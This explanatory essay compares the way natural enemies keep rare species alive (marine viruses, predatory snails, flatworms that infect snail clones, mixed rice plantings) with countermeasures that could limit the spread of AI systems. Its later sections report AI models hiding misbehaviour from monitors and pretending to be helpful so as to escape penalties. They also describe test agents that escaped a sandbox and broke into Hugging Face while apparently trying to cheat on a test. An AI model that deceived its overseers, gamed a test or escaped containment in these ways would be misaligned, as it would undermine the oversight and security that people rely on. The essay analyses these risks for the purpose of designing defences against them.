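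Other researchers dilute seawater with filtered seawater so that bacteria meet fewer enemies. If the bacteria grow faster in more dilute water, enemies were holding them back. A fine filter removes the grazers and a finer one also removes the viruses, so comparing dilutions made with each filter shows how much harm the viruses do. In *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes*, the types that grew fastest without enemies resisted them least. Diluting grazers and viruses together reduced the number of types and made their abundances less even, while diluting grazers alone reduced only the number of types.

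Connors, Coker and colleagues (2026), in *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner*, ran 25 such experiments off the Antarctic Peninsula over two summers. They compared each type's losses with a doubling time predicted from its DNA. *Marinomonas algicola*, predicted to double in 1.6 hours, lost heavily to viruses after algae bloomed. But many types with predicted times under five hours suffered only moderate losses, and *Pelagibacter*, predicted to take nine hours, was among those with the highest turnover. Connors and colleagues call the pattern "kill select winners". The predictions are for the fastest a bacterium could grow, so some of the supposed winners may not have been growing fast at the time.

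Such tests are hard to interpret because of a mismatch in scale. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues acknowledge that it has been hard to strongly support or refute the theory. In newer models, viruses control individual strains, while grazers or nutrients control the community as a whole. A species can contain both susceptible and resistant strains, so it may stay abundant while viruses keep changing which of its strains are common. An analysis that counts species, or close approximations to them, would miss most of this turnover.

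### Predators that overlook rare prey

When a predator attacks common prey disproportionately often, like the bird that became better at spotting brown insects, ecologists call it switching. Murdoch (1969), in *Switching in General Predators*, tested it with seashore snails that drill into mussels and barnacles, relatives of the snails in Connell's barnacle experiments. His baseline for a predator that does not switch is

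*P*₁/*P*₂ = *c* × *N*₁/*N*₂

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of the two prey on offer, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the numbers eaten, and *c* measures the predator's preference. If a snail prefers mussels by two to one, a mixture of five mussels to one barnacle should give a diet of ten to one. A switching snail would eat even more mussels than that when mussels are common, and fewer than the formula predicts when they are rare.

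Snails with a strong preference did not switch. Murdoch offered *Thais* snails two species of mussel, with the favourite making up about 17%, 50% or 83% of the prey. The formula predicted that the favourite would make up 42%, 78% and 95% of their diet, and it actually made up 44%, 85% and 95%. The snails attacked 25% of the favourite species when it was rare and 15% when it was common, which is the opposite of the pattern that protects rare species.

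*Acanthina* snails had only a weak preference between mussels and barnacles, and their diet was easy to change. After four weeks on barnacles alone, they ate 88% barnacles from an equal mixture, compared with 7% after four weeks on mussels. Yet they did not switch when Murdoch only varied the mixture. Different groups settled on different diets, and in one trial with equal numbers of both prey, barnacles made up anywhere from 0% to 94% of a group's diet.

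Murdoch suspected that his containers were too small and uniform. On a real shore, a snail might have several meals in a pure patch of the common prey before it met the rare one. To imitate this, he fed some snails only one kind of prey for four weeks, then gave them a mixture in which that prey was more common. These snails did switch. Over five weeks they attacked 0.5% of the barnacles when barnacles were rare and 16.5% when they were common. For mussels, the figures were 5% and 19%.

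Murdoch showed how learning produces this effect. Suppose a species makes up a share *p* of the prey, and a predator's last meal raises its chance of choosing the same species again by *a*. On the second meal, the share of predators that eat the species is

*p*(*p* + *a*) + (1 − *p*)(*p* − *a*) = *p* + *a*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.1, the common species makes up 86% of second meals, and the rare one 14% instead of 20%. The snails' behaviour gives reason to doubt that this happens widely, since they switched only when their preference was weak and they had eaten a run of meals on the common prey. Murdoch concluded that switching is probably rare in nature and that invertebrate predators generally do not stabilise their prey this way.

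Birds may hold down the common type more readily, because they can form a search image, a heightened ability to notice a prey type they have found often. Bond and Kamil (2006), in *Spatial heterogeneity, predator cognition, and the evolution of color polymorphism*, write that predators that hunt by sight attack the more abundant types disproportionately often. In their experiments, captive blue jays searched for camouflaged moths on a computer screen, and the moths they missed determined how many of each pattern appeared next. Three patterns persisted together, although one was better hidden than the others. When a program bred new patterns from the survivors, the jays often overlooked the unusual ones.

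The better-hidden pattern can still be the more common one. Suppose jays find a fraction 0.6*p* of the moths with a well-hidden pattern and 0.9*p* of those with a conspicuous one, where *p* is each pattern's share of the moths. The shares stop changing when the jays find the same fraction of both, which happens when the well-hidden pattern makes up 60% of the moths and the jays find 36% of each.

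The experiment shows that jays can keep several patterns in a population, but the moths were simulated on a computer and the birds had nothing else to hunt. Wild moths can move, and wild birds can feed elsewhere. Woodland is patchy, so moths that match different backgrounds could survive in different places even if birds never formed search images. Bond and Kamil therefore extended their work to patchy backgrounds.

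### Parasites that adapt to common snails

Parasites can evolve to infect a common host. Some *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, small freshwater snails from New Zealand, reproduce without mating and form clones, lines of genetically near-identical animals. The parasitic flatworm *Microphallus* sterilises the snails it infects. Worms that can infect a common clone find many hosts, so they should spread until the clone starts to decline.

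Dybdahl and Lively, in *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, sampled one snail population every summer for five years and compared each clone's share of the whole population with its share of the infected snails. Infections tracked the clones after a delay. A change in a clone's frequency did not predict the change in its infections over the same period, but it did predict the change a year later. If the worms had infected clones in proportion to their numbers, the two shares would have risen and fallen together.

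They also exposed snails to the worms in the laboratory, where the worms infected the four common clones significantly more often than 40 clones that had been rare throughout the five years. Lively and Dybdahl studied the same kind of adaptation to locally common snails in *Parasite adaptation to locally common host genotypes*.

Field samples alone cannot show that the worms caused the clones to decline, because food or weather could also have favoured some clones. Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution*, kept snails with and without the worms. The genotype that was most common at the start became rarer only where worms were present, and it became more susceptible as the worms evolved, which supports the parasite explanation. But the five summers of field samples are too few to show a repeating cycle, though they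 are enough to detect a delay, and Dybdahl and Lively claim only to have found some of the dynamics the theory predicts.

### How a delay turns a steady check into cycles

A delay matters because enemies continue to attack a type for its past abundance after it has become rare. In a simple illustrative model, let *d*ₜ be the number of percentage points by which a clone's share in year *t* exceeds its long-term level, and let *k* measure how strongly the parasites respond. If they respond at once,

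*d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ − *kd*ₜ

If they respond to the previous year's share,

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ − *kd*ₜ₋₁

Suppose the clone suddenly rises 10 points above its long-term level in year 0.

| Year | No delay, *k* = 0.5 | One-year delay, *k* = 0.5 | One-year delay, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −2.5 | 0 |
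| 6 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 10 |

With no delay, parasites with *k* = 1 would return the clone to its long-term level in a single year. With a one-year delay, the same parasites cause a cycle that repeats every six years and never fades. Weaker parasites cause smaller overshoots, and stronger ones cause cycles that grow. With a two-year delay, the cycles never fade once *k* reaches only about 0.62.

The clone still benefits from being rare, but only after a delay. In year 3 of the last column, it has fallen 10 percentage points below its long-term level, yet it doesn't recover in year 4 because the parasites are still adapted to its earlier, larger share. If its long-term share were under 10%, it would already have died out. A strong check with a long delay can therefore eliminate a type that a weaker or faster check would have preserved. Trees face a similar delay when soil enemies remain for years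 after an adult dies.

Learning also causes delays. When Murdoch moved snails that had eaten only barnacles to a mixture of mostly mussels, barnacles made up 81% of their diet in the first week and 14% in the fifth. Snails that had eaten only mussels never switched to barnacles when barnacles became common, though Murdoch thought the barnacles might have declined in quality. He expected slower adjustments, such as preferences that predators acquire when young or inherit, to make prey numbers oscillate.

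Cycles can also arise without a fixed delay of this kind. *Diversity waves in collapse-driven population dynamics* (2015) models populations that collapse at random, and diversity in the model repeatedly falls and rebounds. These cycles continue if large populations are only somewhat more likely to collapse than small ones, but disappear if the risk is proportional to size. A check that strengthens steeply enough with abundance can therefore prevent the cycles.

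### Disease in uniform fields

When a field is planted with a single variety, every plant can host the same diseases. Rice blast, a fungal disease, spreads from plant to plant, but some rice varieties resist it. Mixing resistant plants into a field can therefore slow an outbreak, much as seedlings of other species slow the spread of disease among a rare tree's seedlings.

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports that farmers in Yunnan, China, planted mixtures of varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Susceptible varieties grown among resistant ones yielded 89% more than in single-variety plots, and blast on them was 94% less severe. By the end of the two years, the farmers had stopped spraying fungicide. The susceptible varieties were glutinous and included Huangkenuo and Zinuo (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2001,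 *Current status and prospects of mixture planting for control of rice blast*).

Less disease may not explain the whole gain in yield. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes in its summary of the experiment that the glutinous rice was taller than the varieties around it and may have caught more light in a mixture. Some combinations of varieties did not control blast at all. The mixture also suited farmers who harvested by hand and could separate the two kinds of grain. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, reports that some farmers in the north-western United States avoid having to separate the grain by mixing wheat varieties that they can harvest and sell together.

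*Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, by Fang, Zhou and colleagues, reports that the benefit of mixing varieties grew with the share of resistant hybrid rice. Control of leaf blast was complete when there were about 15 hybrid plants to each susceptible Huangkenuo plant, so that only about 6% of the plants were susceptible. The experiment is strong evidence that a susceptible type suffers less when it is rare, but it gives little evidence about whether disease would maintain the mixture, because farmers chose the proportions and replanted them. If the fungus evolved to infect the hybrid, about 94% of the plants in such a field would be susceptible to it.

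### What the enemies have in common, and where they differ

In all four cases, the enemy does more damage per individual to the common type because it multiplies on that type, evolves to infect it or learns to find it. The cases differ in how quickly this happens and how it affects the mix of types.

| Enemy and victims | How the enemy follows the common type | Delay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
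| Viruses and bacteria | Multiplies on it | Usually short, but long if the virus has yet to arrive | Steady mixture, or turnover as new strains arrive |
| Jays and moths | Learns to spot it | Short in the experiments | Steady mixture |
| Flatworms and snail clones | Evolves to infect it | About a year | Probably cycles |
| Blast fungus and rice | Multiplies on it | Within a growing season | Less disease, in a mixture that farmers maintain |

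The enemies also differ in how specialised they are. The grazers in the kill-the-winner model do not specialise, so they give rare strains no advantage. Real grazers can be more selective. Connors and colleagues found that the fast-growing *Sulfitobacter* was especially vulnerable to them in early summer. A blue jay eats every kind of moth in the experiment, yet it protects rare patterns because it looks mainly for one pattern at a time and switches to whichever becomes common. By contrast, if a virus cannot infect the new winner, that strain can spread unchecked until the virus evolves to infect it or another virus arrives.

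## Could countermeasures that grow with the number of AI systems protect people in the same way?

Countermeasures could protect people from AI much as natural enemies protect rare trees, but only if they burden each AI system more as AI systems spread, while burdening people far less. A countermeasure is any action by people or their tools that limits the number, reach or harm of AI systems, such as a licensing rule, a program that finds and stops rogue software, or a customer's refusal to buy. In a forest, this burden rises by itself because a tree species' specialised enemies become more common as the species does (Adler and Muller-Landau, 2005). No author seems to have argued in print that countermeasures against AI could work as a Janzen–Connell effect, though several have drawn parts of the comparison.

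### Matching the parts

In this analogy, AI systems together are the common tree species and people are the rare one. People are not rare in number, but the model of two competing species depends on how much each takes of the resources they share. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) lists economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computing resources as things that people and AI agents might compete for. It treats the two as distinct species only on the assumption that the agents act to secure their own survival. When an agent only serves its user, for example by quickly buying event tickets, that user is competing with other people.

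| In the forest | In the analogy |
|---|---|
| Common tree species | AI systems taken together |
| Rare tree species | People |
| Light, water and space | Paid work, authority, computing power, electricity |
| Specialist enemies | Countermeasures that burden AI but not people |
| More deaths per seedling as the species spreads | A heavier burden on each AI system as AI spreads |
| Room for the rare species to recover | Work, resources and control that people keep |

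The condition in the fifth row is the hardest to satisfy. If inspectors shut down 0.5% of all AI systems every year, they would reduce AI's growth rate by the same amount however common it became, like the beetle that always kills 10% of a tree's seeds. The inspections would hold AI back more as it spread only if each system's risk of being shut down rose with the number of systems, perhaps because inspectors learned from each one they caught how to spot others like it.

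Countermeasures would also need a different kind of specialisation. A tree's enemy has to harm one species and spare the others, but a countermeasure that protects people has to harm AI systems in general without harming people. If regulators restricted only the most widely used AI system, its rivals would fill the gap, leaving a more varied set of AI systems but no more room for people.

### Who has compared AI with a competing species?

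Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, developers copy successful designs, and some designs spread faster than others. Competition between companies and between armed forces then favors systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it tends to win. Caution by some developers doesn't solve the problem, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs. As remedies, he considers designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

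According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI resembles an invasive species more than a predator. Predators and their prey occupy different niches, but developers design AI systems to do what people do. Native species that face a strong invader often end up in a diminished role, if they survive. The comparison also weakens the Janzen–Connell analogy, because an introduced plant's specialist enemies may eventually follow it from its native range, whereas AI has no native range and people have to invent the countermeasures.

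Other writers reject comparing AI to a wild species. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) disputes Hendrycks's conclusion, and Human Progress instead compares AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders choose which ones reproduce. If customers and developers keep that power over AI, they don't need anything like a natural enemy. The disagreement is about who does the selecting. A breeder can keep a gentle dog even if it is unproductive, but Hendrycks expects a company that keeps a scrupulous but less profitable AI system to lose to its competitors.

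Something like natural enemies has appeared among computer programs. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, as well as selection that depended on how common a type of program was. But the parasites lived on other programs and did not protect anyone outside Tierra. Boudry adds that Tierra is open only in the sense that people do not directly impose the selection.

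The closest published relative of the analogy is a population model by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They consider agents that pursue goals nobody intended, break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round, a group of *N* agents makes a joint attempt that succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success adds an average of κ agents per member, and the group loses a fraction μ of its members in every round. It grows if

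κ × *p*(*N*) > μ

Larger groups succeed more often because their members search different routes and share what they find. In one illustration, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to grow. The chance of success rises so slowly with size that a group would need about 463 members to reach 20%. Agents therefore do better when they are common, whereas natural enemies make trees do worse when they are common.

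Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss rate μ constant, but they suggest letting it rise with *N*, since larger groups may be easier to detect. The analogy requires this kind of rising burden. In their illustration, doubling a group of 16 raises its chance of success by about 2 percentage points. If a success adds one agent per member and detection raised losses by 3 points with every doubling, the added losses would exceed this gain, and groups of every size would shrink.

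### A toy model

The equations for two tree species can show how strong the check has to be. Let *A* be the abundance of AI and *H* that of people, with growth rates *r*ₐ and *r*ₕ when both are scarce. They compete equally, so each unit of either lowers both growth rates by 1. A countermeasure takes a further *bA* from the growth rate of AI only:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *r*ₐ − (*A* + *H*) − *bA*

(1/*H*) d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ − (*A* + *H*)

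All the numbers that follow are invented. The model is a way of working out what the analogy implies, and it forecasts nothing.

Suppose AI grows at a rate of 2 and people at a rate of 1. Without a countermeasure, AI settles at 2 and people die out. With a countermeasure of strength *b*, AI alone settles at *r*ₐ/(1 + *b*), and a small number of people can increase if *r*ₕ is greater than that. People therefore persist if

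*b* > *r*ₐ/*r*ₕ − 1

With these growth rates, people can increase only if *b* exceeds 1. If *b* is 1.5, AI alone settles at 0.8, which is low enough for people to increase, and AI then settles at 0.67 and people at 0.33.

The same countermeasure fails if the growth rate of AI rises to 4, because AI alone then settles at 1.6 and people decline at a rate of 0.6. *The functional form of specialised predation* makes the same point about enemies too weak to offset the fitness differences between trees. A tree's advantage over its competitors changes slowly, but each generation of AI systems may be more capable than the last. A countermeasure that responds only to the number of AI systems does not get stronger as each one improves.

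A countermeasure also helps people less if it burdens them too, as identity checks meant for AI programs would if they slowed everyone down. Suppose the countermeasure lowers people's growth rate by a quarter as much as it lowers AI's. At *b* = 1.5 and an AI growth rate of 2, people now decline at a rate of 0.1. The table shows how strong the countermeasure must be when people have a growth rate of 1.

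| Growth rate of AI | *b* must exceed, if only AI bears the burden | *b* must exceed, if people bear a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | No value is enough |

In the last row, the countermeasure harms people as well as AI, much as a generalist enemy attacks more than one species. Making it stronger slows people's decline but can never reverse it, because the combined harm from AI and the countermeasure always exceeds people's growth rate.

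People can also reduce the harm each AI system does to them instead of slowing the growth of AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They recommend it because restricting AI becomes harder as more developers can build it. Their examples concern election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers.

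In the toy model, adaptation means that each unit of AI lowers people's growth rate by less than 1. With no countermeasure on AI and an AI growth rate of 2, people persist if adaptation cuts that effect by more than half. With an AI growth rate of 4 and *b* = 1.5, the combination that failed above, a cut of 40% is just enough. Adaptation does not have to get stronger as AI spreads. For example, spam filters that stop the same proportion of messages every year stop more of them as the number grows.

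### How fast would the response have to be?

The toy model assumes that the countermeasure responds immediately. A standard way to add a delay is the delayed logistic equation, in which growth today depends on abundance some time ago:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(*t*) [1 − *x*(*t* − τ)/*K*]

*x* is the abundance of AI, *a* is its growth rate when it is scarce, *K* is the level at which the check would hold it, and τ is the lag. Rao and Preetish (2012) show in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* that how *x* behaves near *K* depends on *a* multiplied by τ. If the product is below 1/*e*, or about 0.37, *x* approaches *K* without overshooting. If it is between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, *x* overshoots *K* and swings around it until the swings die away. If it is above 1.57, the swings continue indefinitely.

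If AI numbers doubled every six months, *a* would be about 0.116 per month. A lag of less than about 3 months would then cause no overshoot, and a lag of more than about 14 months would cause lasting cycles. These figures illustrate the equation and are not estimates of how fast AI systems multiply.

| AI numbers double every | No overshoot if the lag is below | Lasting cycles if the lag is above |
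|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.4 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 1.6 months | 6.8 months |

To avoid an overshoot, people would have to respond within about half the time the number of AI systems takes to double. If that number doubled every six months, a law that took two years to pass and enforce would come too late to prevent lasting cycles in the number of systems.

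Making the check stronger does not help in this equation, because it lowers *K* but leaves the swings as large in proportion to it. With a lag of 14 months and a doubling time of six months, AI could double more than twice and reach up to about five times *K* before the response caught up. People might lose things during the overshoot that they could not get back when AI numbers fell.

The equation may exaggerate the danger, because it applies the lag to everything that limits AI. A shortage of chips or electricity would limit growth at once and dampen the swings. The result also depends on how the delay enters the equation. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) describes an alternative version that cannot sustain cycles, although a long delay drives the population extinct. *Periodicity in delayed self-regulation is a predator-prey process*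 (2025) connects the original equation's cycles with those of predators and prey, which gives some support for using it to model a check by enemies.

### Who pays for the check?

Natural enemies feed on their host, so a common host supports more of them. In the model of two tree species, the strength of the check therefore depended on *e*, the rate at which attacks turn into new enemies. Shutting down AI systems does not produce more inspectors, so *e* is zero unless someone decides to hire them.

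A fee on every AI system would raise money for inspections but would not be enough by itself. If the fee is 1 unit per system and an inspection costs 20, the fees cover inspections of 5% of the systems, however many there are. Beetles do better because each one also finds seeds more easily where seeds are common. Some countermeasures have a similar advantage. Once a security company has written a program that recognises a widely used AI model, it can run the program against every copy at little extra cost, so the most common models justify the most effort.

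Human attention does not grow with the number of AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026) model two kinds of behaviour among AI systems in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Aligned systems use some of their resources to help people, while self-directed systems use all of theirs to copy themselves. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, disrupts all the systems at once, and people can choose to restore mainly the aligned ones. Natural selection can then favour some alignment as a kind of insurance against these shocks.

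People could also favour aligned AI systems by restoring only those systems after shocks, but this takes the same scarce effort as harming misaligned ones. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each system's share shrinks as AI systems multiply, so the pressure on each system weakens as AI spreads, whereas the pressure from a tree's enemies grows as the tree becomes more common. Suppose shocks hit in 2% of AI generations and alignment reduces a system's growth by 10%. Even if people never help the wrong system, selection stops favouring alignment once the systems can do about a fifth as much to restore themselves as people do for them.

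People may also be unwilling to stay vigilant, because vigilance takes individual effort but may benefit everyone. In Lo and Zhao's model, the practice of telling aligned systems from self-directed ones dies out if everyone shares the benefit equally. If vigilant people keep some of the benefit for themselves, vigilance can survive, but only if enough people practise it from the start. Governments pay for shared benefits of this kind by taxing everyone, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their result. But unlike control by beetles, a tax needs political support.

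### Is survival enough?

Coexistence theory requires only that a species be able to recover from a handful of individuals. That standard is too low for protecting people, because countermeasures could meet it even if they let the human population fall that far.

The toy model can meet a higher standard, but at a price. When both persist, people settle at

*H* = *r*ₕ − (*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ)/*b*

With growth rates of 2 and 1, people would have an abundance of 1 without AI. A countermeasure of strength 1.5 leaves them with a third of that. Keeping half takes a strength of 2, and keeping 90% takes a strength of 10, ten times the strength needed for survival. A planner could still use the theory if the target were a share that people find acceptable, rather than survival alone.

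Lo and Zhao also find that natural selection can preserve some helpful behaviour among AI systems while the human population still declines, because this limited help does not offset the harm from a growing number of self-directed systems.

### Software copies without distance

In Janzen's account, natural enemies do most of their damage near the parent tree. But a copy of a program can start running on another continent within minutes, so it might seem out of reach of anything like a Janzen–Connell effect.

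Stump and Chesson showed that specialist enemies can protect rare species without staying near adult trees. Countermeasures against AI do not need to stay in one place either, because a security warning can travel as fast as a program. Identical copies of an AI system also share weaknesses, as rice plants of one variety do, and Lo and Zhao's insurance mechanism relies on this tendency of related systems to fail together.

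If only some countries impose countermeasures, AI systems can multiply in the others and still offer their services in the countries that have them. Forests have nothing quite like this, since seedlings cannot choose to grow where their enemies are absent. Countermeasures would have to apply almost everywhere, or at least wherever the systems have customers.

### AI systems that can see the check coming

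Trees can evolve defences, but unlike some AI systems, they cannot recognise when they are being checked and behave differently while the check lasts. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a heavier penalty can backfire even if no system plans anything. Inspectors cut the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10% of the genuine cases of either kind. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and copying itself outside the inspectors' reach reduces it by 20%.

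| Penalty (cut in growth) | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|
| 10% | Self-directed |
| 30% | Genuinely helpful |
| 90% | Pretending to help |

Genuine helpfulness spreads only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfishness is still an advantage. Above it, honest systems lose too much when inspectors punish them by mistake, while systems that only pretend to be helpful always escape the penalty.

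A countermeasure that intensifies as AI spreads could therefore grow past the range in which it is useful. Under the same equations, no penalty would be too heavy if inspectors made mistakes in 5% of cases instead of 10%. A check that tightens with the number of AI systems would therefore also have to become more accurate.

Evolving resistance does not always free a species from its natural enemies. Bacteria evolve resistance to viruses, and the worms that infect New Zealand's freshwater snails keep adapting to whichever clones have become common. People also restrain one another, even though they can anticipate punishment and lie. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie propose the layers of defence that societies have built against dangerous people as a framework for AI safety. But dangerous people think at roughly the same speed as the police.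 The worms take about a year to catch up with a snail clone, and a similar delay in countering AI might be far too long.

A contest between defences and evasion could also harm bystanders. *Contration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that competition between autonomous programs could escalate partly because of people's defences, and that safeguards and regulation could become counterproductive. In the toy model, such a contest would add to the burden on people by using up resources they need.

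### Countermeasures that run on AI

AI itself could solve the problems of cost and speed. Detection software that uses AI can multiply as quickly as the systems it watches, like a natural enemy that breeds as fast as its host, and it can react in seconds. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a recommendation by Bernardi and colleagues that societies adopt AI-enhanced cyber defence.

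The defenders would also use chips, electricity and money, adding to the competition that people face. If stronger defence always requires more AI, people bear some of the burden, and the table for the toy model shows how quickly this can make any check inadequate. The defenders might also share flaws with the systems they watch, especially if the same company built both, and a single trick could then disable the check everywhere at once.

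When its targets become scarce, a specialist beetle starves, but an AI defender can move on to other work and compete with people for it. Building defenders that cannot do other work would reduce this risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance between AI's offensive and defensive capabilities as uncertain, and calls current efforts to make societies resilient to AI uneven and largely untested.

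### When people need AI

People use AI because it helps them, whereas rare trees gain nothing from the common species that shades them. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (2025), a survey of how people and AI agents interact, argues that the relationship goes beyond competition or cooperation and becomes a "recursive partnership" in which each side redefines what the other can do. If AI raises people's growth rate, people can persist with a weaker countermeasure, and a very strong one would reduce that benefit. A sensible countermeasure would then target only the harmful uses of AI, as a specialist enemy targets one species.

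AI may also depend on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that cannot recover from shocks without people cannot drive the human population to zero. As people decline, fewer systems come back after each shock, so AI shrinks and the human population recovers. In one simulation, AI then grew again and the cycle restarted. AI here resembles a specialist enemy that cannot outlast its host, with people as the host. This protection lasts only while AI systems need people to recover from shocks.

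Once AI systems can restore themselves well enough to keep growing on their own, the outcome in the model can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different sequences of shocks. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour became common enough within ten human generations to secure people's growth. In others, AI multiplied too quickly at the start and people declined. People then gave AI systems less support, so the systems had less reason to help them. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, partly because nobody knows the true parameter values.

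Dependence on AI could also weaken people's will to limit it. A company that cannot operate without AI has a reason to oppose any rule that becomes stricter as AI spreads, and the number of such companies will grow just as the rule needs to tighten. Relaxing controls may undo their effects quickly. Suppose helping people reduces a system's growth by 5% in each AI generation, and one human generation spans 50 AI generations. If people lift the controls and then support all systems alike, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its former value within one human generation.

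## Do countermeasures against AI in fact grow as AI systems spread?

Countermeasures against AI multiplied in 2026, but few burden each AI system more as the number of systems rises. Most take effect when a company passes a certain size or after an accident, and some weaken as AI spreads. Attackers of ordinary software are the closest match to natural enemies because they concentrate on whatever software is most common, but their attacks also harm the people who use it.

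### Laws that begin at a certain size

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also designate a model for other reasons, including its reach, which the Act presumes is wide once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

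That user count is the closest measure in these laws of how far an AI system has spread. But it is a single threshold, so reaching 10,000 business users can trigger the extra duties, but those duties do not increase as more users join.

Maximum fines in the EU do grow with a company's size. For practices banned by the EU AI Act, such as social scoring, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company with a turnover of €250 million therefore risks 14% of it. The share falls to 7% at €500 million and is still 7% at €50 billion, where the maximum fine is €3.5 billion. Because the largest companies don't risk a larger share of their turnover, the threat holds them back no more than it holds back a competitor a hundredth of their size.

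Illinois also uses thresholds. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

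Above the threshold, this burden shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows. A penalty of $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.006% for one that earns $50 billion. The cost of the audit probably also shrinks as a share of revenue, since a company with a hundred times the revenue is unlikely to need an audit that costs a hundred times as much. By contrast, the burden that natural enemies place on a tree species gets heavier as the species spreads.

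A threshold can still raise the average burden for a time. Suppose ten developers each run a tenth of all AI systems, and only one earns more than $500 million. The audit rule then covers 10% of the systems. If growth brings five more developers above the threshold, the rule covers 60%. Once all ten are above it, the rule covers every system, and further growth can't increase its coverage.

The number of such laws is also growing. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has passed a narrower one on internal reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. AI was spreading throughout this period, but there are too few laws to tell whether lawmakers were responding to the number of systems, to what the systems could do, or to each other.

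The EU moved the other way in one respect, by postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement. But most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless the developer significantly changes the design. Systems released early will therefore be regulated more lightly than later ones, somewhat as an introduced plant can spread before its enemies catch up.

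### How long did the response to the July attack take?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on it, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

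Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours.

The table counts the weeks from 13 July, when the attack ended.

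| Response | Date in 2026 | Weeks after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | Under 1 |
| Anthropic reports three break-ins by its own models | 30 July | 2 |
| OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 18 August | 5 |
| Six companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | 11 |
| Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry | 30 September | 11 |
| Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | 13 |
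| Commission demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 26 October | 15 |
| European Commission questions both companies | By 24 November | 19 at most |
| Deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors | 31 December | 24 |

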